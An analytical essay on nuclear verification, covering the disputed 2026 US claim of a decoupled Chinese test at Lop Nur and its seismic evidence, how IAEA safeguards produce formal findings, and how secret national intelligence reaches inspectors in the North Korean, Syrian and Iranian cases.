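On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. He said one of them took place on 22 June 2020 (Michigan Public, 2026). This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). In 2019 American officials had expressed only "concerns", and had said that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

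DiNanno also said that China had used "decoupling" to hide its tests. Decoupling means setting off the device inside a large underground cavity, so that less of the blast's energy enters the rock as seismic waves.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day in a statement quoted in Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. He said the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On the date in question, he said, it had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and more detailed analysis had not changed that.

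In an interview five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the interview, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), includes this claim but leaves out the threshold. Li also accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. The timing gives that charge some support, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

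On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw called it "a singular explosion", with "very little possibility" of anything else (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw also ruled out a mining blast and said the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw declined to say whether there was further intelligence.

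That day Floyd said in another statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500-tonne level. Floyd added that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Floyd's two statements can be reconciled. The network had detected two small tremors but could not identify them as consistent with a nuclear explosion. Kitov's study lists only one event in the region in that day's Reviewed Event Bulletin, more than an hour later, so the tremors were evidently left out. A careful reader of the 6 February statement might have guessed that small tremors remained possible, but many people would have taken it to mean that nothing had happened. China had already used it that way by the time Floyd mentioned the tremors. Osugi considers the change between the statements unexplained and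 suggests that American officials may have been in touch with the CTBTO.

### One weak signal

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, published its own analysis on 19 February. According to Liang, it found a small signal at 09:18 from the direction of Lop Nur, with compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves. An explosion or a natural earthquake could produce that pattern, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. NORSAR therefore could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

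The location is uncertain too. A single array can estimate direction from the order in which the wave reaches its sensors, and distance from the time between the arrivals of the compressional and shear waves. Both estimates are rough when the signal is faint. At 720 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in direction moves the estimated source by about 60 kilometres. Yeaw placed the explosion at the Lop Nur test grounds, but Osugi puts the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 kilometres from the site.

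*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German research institute SWP, treats the two tremors as grounds for suspicion. If a device exploded in a cavity and the roof then fell in, there would be two signals in quick succession. This is a reasonable idea, but a collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, and the coordinates in Floyd's statement are almost 60 kilometres apart. Location errors could account for the gap, but they would also make it hard to use the pair as evidence of a collapse. SWP describes both events as explosions, which the CTBTO has not done.

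Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, and saw no significant changes. This is weak evidence that no test took place, because the images cover one part of a large site and a test deep in an existing tunnel might leave no visible trace on the surface.

They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found one event that day, of magnitude 4.1, about 200 kilometres from the site. It occurred at 6:38 p.m. local time, or 10:38 UTC if they used official Chinese time. The event in the CTBTO's bulletin was also at 10:38 UTC, with a magnitude of 3.87, so it is almost certainly the same tremor. Kitov considers it too strong for anyone to mistake for a hidden test. It also came 80 minutes after the time Yeaw gave.

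Kitov then searched for events too weak to appear in the bulletin, using waveform cross-correlation. This method uses the recording of a known event as a template to find weaker signals of the same shape. Kitov says it can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, and that in earlier trials it added 50% to 70% more events to the bulletin. News reports had given a date but no time, so Kitov searched three whole days, from 21 to 23 June 2020, with 76 templates from the surrounding region.

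The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity, which Kitov takes as a sign of mining and other industry. If those times are in UTC, the alleged test took place during the busiest part of the day for blasting. Kitov didn't identify any of the events as a possible nuclear test, and no analyst had yet checked them. The study shows that weak tremors are common in the region, so it is riskier to draw conclusions from a single one. But it wasn't designed to examine the two tremors at 09:18 and doesn't identify their cause.

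### How much could a cavity hide?

Seismologists often estimate the yield of an explosion in hard rock with a formula:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT)

At 500 tonnes this gives a magnitude of 4.2. At Yeaw's magnitude of 2.75, it gives about 5 tonnes. Another quarter of a point would double the yield, so small errors in magnitude matter a lot. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. For comparison, *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests China carried out at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. The weakest shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

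All these yields assume that the explosive was packed tightly into the rock. In a cavity, the true yield could be much larger. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in a salt dome, and would probably reduce it by 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. If NORSAR's estimate is right, the same tremor could therefore come from very different explosions:

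| Where the device went off | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 times | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 210–1,050 tonnes |

The geology is in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

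Decoupling works, but it is difficult. Kitov mentions a Soviet explosion in a cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union did not detect. Hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and in hard rock the hot gases may leak through cracks, where radionuclide stations could detect them. Osugi notes that nobody has announced any radioactive traces from June 2020, but this weakens the American case only a little, because a small test that leaked nothing would leave no traces.

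SWP takes an estimate of 10 tonnes, which it attributes to the State Department, and multiplies it by 20 to 40 on the assumption that the blast took place in a cavity. It argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes was probably nuclear, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But the main reason to assume a cavity is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without the cavity, the estimate stays at 10 tonnes, which is within the range of an ordinary chemical blast. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive but says governments should take the accusation seriously.

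### A threshold with room underneath

The shared data did narrow the argument. American officials, the CTBTO and NORSAR all agree that the ground shook very slightly at 09:18 UTC. If China had set off an explosion equivalent to several thousand tonnes of TNT in solid rock that day, stations around the world would have recorded it, and China could hardly have denied it.

The remaining disagreement is about events that the network cannot identify. The United States alleges a test of a size and kind that the network would probably miss, so the lack of a clear detection does little to refute the claim. China cites the same lack of detection as proof of innocence. Both governments can hold their positions without disputing any recording, and how far others believe them depends partly on what they already thought of each. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the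 Polish research institute PISM, noted on 17 February that no other government had confirmed the American claim.

According to Liang, the National Academies judged that tests of under 100 tonnes could help a state with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help it improve more advanced designs. A network with a detection threshold of 500 tonnes would therefore detect some useful tests and miss others, and decoupling would let larger tests go undetected.

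The detection threshold can be lower at known test sites, where seismologists can use recordings of past explosions as templates. Liang quotes a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which said the limit at such sites could be "a few tons of TNT yield or less". But a decoupled test of about 100 tonnes in hard rock could still look that small.

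Some disputes could remain even with better sensors, because the treaty bans any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. The United States reads it as a ban on any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and Liang describes this as the common understanding of the states that negotiated the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez say that states have no agreed definition and that permitted experiments are technically hard to distinguish from banned ones. Two governments could agree that a small device had gone off in a tunnel and still disagree about whether it broke the treaty.

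An inspection in 2020 might have helped, because inspectors could have sampled the soil for radioactive gases. The United States could have requested one within days, using its own intelligence, but it would have had to persuade 30 members of the Council with whatever evidence it was willing to share before inspectors could go. It would also have had to choose an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart, to meet the Protocol's limits. The two locations in Floyd's statement wouldn't fit in one such area. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five years later, the short-lived gases would have decayed.

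### Talks between the two governments

With no treaty procedure available, the United States raised the matter with China directly. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been "quietly holding talks" with China about its nuclear arsenal and its compliance with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), which relays the same report, adds that the talks took place alongside international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that the Americans asked China to answer the accusations. These talks resembled the treaty's clarification procedure, except that China had no deadline and other governments had no right to hear the answer.

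The United States is also working on its own ability to detect small tests. Its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data, which would explain why DiNanno sounded so much surer than earlier officials. If the results stay secret, American analysts will be able to learn more from the shared recordings than anyone else, and other governments will again have to trust conclusions they can't check.

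*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites, which Rodgers and Bermudez had recommended. SWP reports, though, that China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. Visits now would probably reveal little about June 2020. But if the two governments also let each other put seismometers near the tunnels, they could detect much smaller explosions in future and send the recordings to Vienna for everyone else to see.

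## How the IAEA turns inspections into a formal finding

Unlike the CTBTO, the IAEA keeps most of its data confidential, and its Board of Governors votes on what the evidence means. Most of the steps between the measurement and the vote follow a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state without nuclear weapons signs its own version, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

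### Checking the books

A state first declares its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Uranium still in a mine or ore mill doesn't count. The state divides its plants into areas where it can measure the material going in or out. It reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of that month, and from time to time it measures all the material it has.

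Inspectors are looking for diversion, which means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use for weapons or for an unknown purpose. For each area they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + material received or produced − material shipped out − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, separates another 800 and ships out 790, so its books show 210 kilograms. If inspectors measure 207, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

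A gap like that may appear even if nobody has diverted any plutonium, because some of it sticks to the pipes and measurements are imprecise. Suppose the errors over the year have a standard deviation of 4 kilograms, or 0.5% of the plutonium separated. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, as a "significant quantity". If inspectors raised the alarm only when the gap was above 8 kilograms, they would suspect an honest plant about 2% of the time but miss half of all diversions of exactly 8 kilograms. If they raised it at 4 kilograms, they would catch 84% of those diversions but suspect an honest plant 16% of the time.

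Under INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion for each area is therefore the amount of material unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy, and someone still has to decide whether that amount matters.

Seals and cameras make inspectors less dependent on such calculations. Inspectors can tell from a seal whether someone has opened a container, though the seal doesn't prevent it. A camera above a storage pond can record a crane lifting fuel out. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors lose track of the material and may have to measure it again.

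INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors can go |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the initial declaration | Anywhere that the declaration or an earlier inspection indicates nuclear material |
| Routine | To check later reports and measure material | Agreed points in declared plants, and the plants' records |
| Special | To follow up when the state's information is inadequate | Other places, in agreement with the state |

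The state has a good deal of control over how it is inspected. It can reject individual inspectors and have officials accompany the rest. It usually gets between a day and a week of notice before a routine inspection, although the IAEA can carry out some without warning. Routine inspections at a reactor can take up no more than 50 inspector-days a year.

If the state refuses a special inspection, the Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay, even while the state and the IAEA still disagree about whether the inspection is necessary.

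Inspectors also take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. A laboratory can measure the isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) in particles too small to see. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium only to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. It could be innocent, since second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country.

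### Declared material and all material

These checks all work best at sites the IAEA knows about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting its declared sites. In March 1995 the Board reiterated that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations, according to the IAEA (2013). A declaration is correct if the listed material is where it should be, and complete if the state left nothing out.

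To judge completeness, the Secretariat (the IAEA's staff under the Director General) evaluates the state as a whole. The IAEA (2014) set out this approach in a paper for the Board. Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, samples, satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. For example, if a state buys far more uranium than its reactors could use, they will want to know why. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that Russia has objected to safeguards that it calls "intelligence-driven".

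The Secretariat then draws one of two main conclusions about a state each year. The narrower one is that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. A state could receive this conclusion every year while running a secret plant. The "broader conclusion" is that all nuclear material in the state has stayed in peaceful use, which means the Secretariat also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The Secretariat can draw the broader conclusion only if the state has an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

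The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025, according to a statement to the Board by the EU (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states that had both agreements in force. These states normally get the narrower conclusion until the evaluation is finished.

The IAEA's figures for 2024 give a fuller breakdown of the 190 states where it applied safeguards:

| Group | States |
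|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 75 |
| Additional protocol in force, but only the narrower conclusion | 61 |
| No additional protocol, and only the narrower conclusion | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement, but neither conclusion | 15 |
| No comprehensive agreement | 8 |

Subtracting the other groups from the 182 states with comprehensive agreements leaves these 15. Most of them probably have an outdated version of the simplified rules for states with little nuclear material. The IAEA explains that this version doesn't require a state to send even an initial report.

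The last eight are the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, along with India, Israel and Pakistan. The five choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. In the other three countries, safeguards cover only particular facilities or materials. The United States and China have therefore never had to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA.

The broader conclusion allows the IAEA to inspect a state less often. Once the agency is satisfied that the state has no secret plant for separating plutonium, it can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

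A state can lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because wartime conditions kept inspectors from some declared material. It still drew the narrower conclusion, and the EU says the agency found no signs of a proliferation concern. The lack of a broader conclusion is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because the states without one include some that inspectors suspect, some they can't reach and some they haven't finished evaluating.

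### The legal tests

When the Secretariat finds something more serious, the Director General reports it to the Board, which can use either of two legal tests. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute covers "any non-compliance which [the Board] finds to have occurred". Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 applies if the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

To use Article XII.C, the Board has to decide that the state broke its obligations, but under paragraph 19 it only has to decide that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion. The lower standard makes it harder for a state to escape a finding by hiding evidence, but also makes false alarms more likely, because a state with poor records could fail the test without having diverted anything. Paragraph 19 therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections provided, and to give the state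 "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

The state can't appeal against a paragraph 19 finding. It can take most other disputes about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides, but INFCIRC/153 excludes these findings from arbitration.

The tests also have different consequences. Under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, while under paragraph 19 it "may". The Board has treated even "shall" as leaving it some choice about timing. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report the breach to the Council until September 2026, when it passed a second resolution.

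The wording also leaves room for argument. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) notes that the governing documents use different terms, which has led to debate about non-compliance, and that "diversion" is not a term of art.

### From evidence to votes

Staff decide whether samples match a declaration and whether an explanation is credible. This technical judgement more or less ends with the Director General's report, after which the Board votes.

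The Board has 35 members and generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). The outgoing Board designates 13 members for their advanced nuclear technology, so in practice the United States, Russia and China always have seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22. Every Board member has one vote, and none has a veto.

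Governments can treat similar evidence differently. In 2004 and 2005 the IAEA examined nuclear work that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, asked whether the Board had found either country in non-compliance and, if so, why it hadn't reported that to the Security Council. He wanted the Board to correct the record and respond consistently in future. If states expect the Board to be more lenient with some than with others, its findings will deter them less.

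Outsiders can't easily check whether the Board is being consistent, because they see only some of the documents:

| Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| A state's declarations and the inspectors' measurements | IAEA staff who need them, and the Board where necessary |
| Inspection results and the conclusion for each area | The state concerned |
| The Director General's report on a state | Member governments, unless the Board releases it |
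| The full annual safeguards report | Member governments |
| The annual Safeguards Statement and summary | Everyone, once the Board agrees |

In June 2026, for instance, Australia asked the Board to release the statement and summary for 2025 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

Restricted IAEA papers often become public. The Director General's report on Iran of 4 June 2026 was in the news the same day, when ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) described a "confidential report". *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is marked "Restricted Distribution" on its cover, but a website about arms control law has posted it. The measurements behind such reports seldom leak, so outsiders can often read the IAEA's reasoning but can't redo its analysis, as they could with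 the CTBTO's recordings.

### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea was the first state to go through the whole process over suspected undeclared material. In May 1992 it declared seven sites and about 90 grams of plutonium, about 1% of a significant quantity. It said it had separated the plutonium in 1989 from 89 defective fuel rods. The IAEA began ad hoc inspections the same month it received the declaration.

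North Korea had separated the plutonium at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Such a plant turns used fuel into plutonium and liquid waste that still contains traces of plutonium. If the product and the waste come from the same fuel, their plutonium should have the same mix of isotopes. Inspectors sampled both, and the mixes didn't match.

Hans Blix, the Director General, later explained this to the Security Council. According to the IAEA's text of the briefing, the waste indicated that "some plutonium should exist which has not been declared". Blix didn't know whether the amount was a few grams, which would have made little military difference, or several kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb. He added that states often make mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up. It had resolved some of North Korea's smaller discrepancies,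 but the large ones remained.

To estimate how much plutonium was missing, inspectors needed to examine more of the waste. They suspected that North Korea had stored some of it at two sites it had not declared as nuclear. IAEA officials had visited one building on 14 September 1992 and wanted to return to take samples from its below-ground level. According to the IAEA's formal report, they raised this with North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi, in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December. The IAEA understood that North Korea would give the next inspection team, in January, the information needed to resolve the discrepancies.

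On 9 February 1993, Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites. According to the United Nations, North Korea offered to keep discussing the discrepancies but refused access. Its stated reason was that the buildings were military.

At a closed meeting later that month, IAEA officials showed the Board American satellite photographs in which North Korea appeared to be disguising waste storage near the plant. Few of the governments there could have checked a laboratory's isotope ratios, but all of them could look at a photograph. However, the photographs came from one government with an obvious interest in the outcome. They could support the case for visiting the sites but not establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

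On 25 February the Board endorsed Blix's request. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board called for cooperation again on 18 March but had received no positive response by the end of the month, according to the IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993). In that resolution, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred it to the Security Council.

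The title of the IAEA's formal report to its members and the United Nations refers to both legal tests: North Korea's non-compliance, and the agency's inability to verify that the country had not diverted material. By asking for access, the IAEA had turned a technical dispute that few could follow into a simple question of whether the inspectors got in. Governments that doubted the laboratory results could still see that North Korea had refused an inspection the Board had approved. The refusal was a warning sign, but it didn't prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, since a state might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

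The Security Council passed the resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. The resolution urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its agreement but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. In September, according to a United Nations document, Choi told Blix that the nuclear issue was "a political issue" and that the IAEA should not insist on inspection alone.

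The technical part of the process worked well, and inspectors caught a false declaration within months even though North Korea had declared only a tiny amount of plutonium. The later steps were slower and less effective. The referral came 51 days after the request for a special inspection, and the Council's resolution took another 40. Test ban inspectors, by comparison, would have six days to arrive. North Korea's plutonium would not decay during the delay, but the state had three months to move or bury the waste.

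### A vote compared with a data feed

The IAEA's inspection process ends in a dated document with a definite next step, and that document can serve as the common trigger in Park's model. When the United States accused China of nuclear testing in February 2026, other governments had no such document to vote on, so they could easily avoid taking a position.

A vote also gives a dissatisfied great power something to oppose, but one government usually can't stop the Board alone. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Either country can still veto action by the Council, so the Council may be unable to enforce a finding that a majority of the Board has made, although other states can respond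 with their own sanctions.

Everyone, including the accused state, learns from the vote count at the same time which governments are unlikely to join a response. A nearly unanimous vote should make punishment more credible. A split among the great powers could make it less credible than holding no vote, because the accused state would know which of them it could count on.

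## How secret national intelligence enters an international body

The Board can vote only on evidence that reaches it, and inspectors seldom find a secret plant without help. They can visit declared sites and follow up odd measurements, but they can't tap telephones or recruit a scientist as a spy. Governments can, and some learn of a breach long before inspectors do.

Governments don't always share the intelligence they collect. In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help to unite other countries against Pakistan, but they kept it secret. The case comes from *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), a book by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that grew partly out of their article *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019).

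### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson say a state faces a disclosure dilemma when it would both gain and lose by publishing what it knows. Other governments may join in pressing the violator to stop, but the violator, or anyone else the state spies on, may work out how it got the information and adapt. People whose calls have been intercepted can change how they communicate, and a government that finds an informer can imprison or kill that person.

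Carnegie and Carson give an example from the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders sent people to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence. The United States won a great deal of support by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but a CIA memo in March 1963 warned that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

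A state could publish its conclusion without the sensitive details, a practice intelligence officers call "scrubbing". But other governments then have little to check, and they know the accuser has a stake in the outcome. The IAEA has this problem even when states share intelligence with it privately. According to Hibbs, a government may degrade its photographs before handing them over, which makes it harder for the agency to tell whether they are authentic.

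A government can also show the full evidence only to close allies, but Carnegie and Carson point out that these are often not the governments it needs to persuade. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a suspected nuclear programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

One proposed way to share secret intelligence is through a monitoring body that can keep it confidential. A state gives the evidence to a few of the body's staff, who check it and tell everyone their conclusion without revealing the details. The body needs secure storage and strict rules on who can see what, and governments have to believe that its staff are competent and fairly neutral.

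Suppose exposing a breach is worth 10 to a state, but publishing the evidence would mean losing sources worth 15. The state keeps quiet. If it tells only the monitoring body, and there is a one in five chance that the details leak, the expected loss falls to 3. A finding that rests on hidden evidence will convince fewer governments, so suppose it is worth only 6. The state still gains 3 overall, and it would gain something as long as the chance of a leak stayed below 40%.

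Secrecy therefore doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but shared information anyway because the systems kept almost everyone else out.

The international tribunal for war crimes in Yugoslavia provides some support for the argument. Its prosecutors adopted rules to protect confidential evidence. The United States, which had long resisted handing over intelligence, then gave the prosecutors material that helped them indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

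### Did better secrecy bring in more intelligence?

Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the argument on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence that governments disclosed to the agency and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

Intelligence sharing that is meant to stay secret is hard to measure. The documents in Carnegie and Carson's replication data come from the IAEA and from public collections such as the CIA's online reading room, the US National Archives and the Wilson Center. These collections probably contain much more about American intelligence than about Russian or Chinese intelligence. If the IAEA now keeps secrets better, the collections may miss more of the recent sharing, and the true increase would be larger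 than the measured one. But journalists and researchers may have paid more attention to the IAEA after the Gulf War, which would make the measured increase too large.

The timing is a bigger problem. Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after the IAEA improved its secrecy, and argue that the end of the Cold War made those reforms politically possible. But the end of the Cold War could also have increased sharing directly, because the United States had less reason to protect a useful partner such as Pakistan. Inspectors also gained new powers in the 1990s, and some countries gave up weapons programmes for their own reasons. South Africa, for instance, dismantled its bombs around the time apartheid was ending.

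In the book, Carnegie and Carson consider the Cold War as an alternative explanation and distinguish American allies from other states. The distinction is useful because their theory predicts that a government will mostly share evidence against its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gave the IAEA intelligence on 2 of 10 rivals before the reforms and 6 of 10 afterwards, but on 1 of 10 allies in both periods. A general American shift towards openness could not explain that pattern, because it would have affected allies too. But the pattern could still be explained by a change that affected only rivals. For example, American officials may have stopped worrying that an accusation would push a country towards Moscow.

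Better secrecy probably led to more sharing, since the mechanism is plausible and officials expressed worry about their sources in documents from before the reforms. The effect on nuclear facilities is less certain because it depends on a longer chain of causes, and because the number of *suspected* facilities depends partly on how hard other governments are looking. More sharing could even raise that number at first.

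### From tip to report

In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that intelligence agencies and monitoring bodies need each other. Agencies are better at finding the first clue to a hidden site, while monitoring bodies are better placed to follow it up because governments see them as legitimate and let them inspect sites. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both, but considers it essential to checking arms control agreements and wants it to become more common.

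The Syrian case shows how the IAEA follows up a tip. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert. In April 2008, American officials told the IAEA that the destroyed building was a secret nuclear reactor, which Syria had been constructing with North Korean help. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA at the time, described the investigation in *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (Schulte, 2010).

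Secret national intelligence usually reaches the IAEA through the Director General's office or the head of the safeguards department, as a document, an electronic file or a closed briefing at an embassy. Two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, described this process in an assessment quoted in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* by Peter Jenkins, British ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006.

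The staff then compare the tip with what they already have. Schulte says inspectors gathered information from various sources before visiting Syria. They also obtained commercial satellite images during the investigation. These images are useful partly because inspectors can ask a state about them without revealing what a spy satellite saw.

Next, the inspectors question the accused state. This gives an innocent state a chance to explain, but it also shows a guilty one where the inspectors are looking. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and refused to answer questions about it or about some suspicious purchases.

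Syria also let the inspectors visit the bombed site once, in June 2008, but turned down their request to see three others. The inspectors took samples at the bombed site, and laboratories found particles of man-made uranium in them that Syria had never declared. Syria said the particles had come from Israeli weapons. The IAEA considered this a "low probability", and outside experts noted that the particles were not depleted uranium, the kind that some munitions contain.

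By then the inspectors had evidence of their own, so a government that distrusted the United States could no longer dismiss the whole case as an American claim. But the particles could have come from other work at the site or from elsewhere in Syria, so they didn't prove that the building was a reactor.

The IAEA reported only what it could support. The Director General told the Board in June 2009 that Syria's information did "not adequately support its assertions about the nature of the site". The agency waited until May 2011 to report that the building was very likely a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance the following month.

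### Too late to look

The United States told inspectors about the reactor seven months after the bombing, so they never saw it. By June 2008 Syria had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, publicly criticised the delay in informing the inspectors.

Better secrecy at the IAEA might not have helped. The agency can protect a source's identity, but it can't investigate a building without showing an interest in it. Inspectors would have had to ask Syria for access to the site, and Syria would then have known that someone had found it. Israel was planning an air strike, so it had an obvious reason to avoid that.

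States also choose which breaches to report. Carnegie and Carson expect them to share evidence against rivals and withhold evidence against friends, and nobody else can tell what they are holding back. Suppose three allies and three rivals of the United States are cheating, and American intelligence knows about all six. If the United States reports only the rivals, the IAEA may reach three accurate findings and still give the false impression that only America's rivals cheat. Carnegie and Carson regard this as a subtle form of power, because a well-informed state can decide whom the inspectors investigate without giving them orders.

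A monitoring body would depend less on such states if it ran its own intelligence service. But the service would be expensive, and governments don't want to create one that could be turned against them.

### Iran and the documents it could not see in full

In 2004, German intelligence obtained documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on nuclear weapons. According to a former German official cited by Jenkins, they came from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled opposition group. The IAEA referred to the activities described in them as the "alleged studies". ElBaradei and some of his advisers doubted at first that the documents were authentic, but the agency took them more seriously in early 2008, after new information seemed to support them.

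In November 2011, Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei in 2009, made the documents the core of a report on Iran. Jenkins says the report persuaded European governments to adopt harsh sanctions. Iran had been saying since 2008 that the evidence was falsified, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), a think tank in Washington.

Iran never saw all the material, and Jenkins says it contained errors that nobody has satisfactorily explained. Jenkins has no proof that anyone forged it, but thinks it is reasonable to suspect forgery because several governments wanted to keep up the pressure on Iran.

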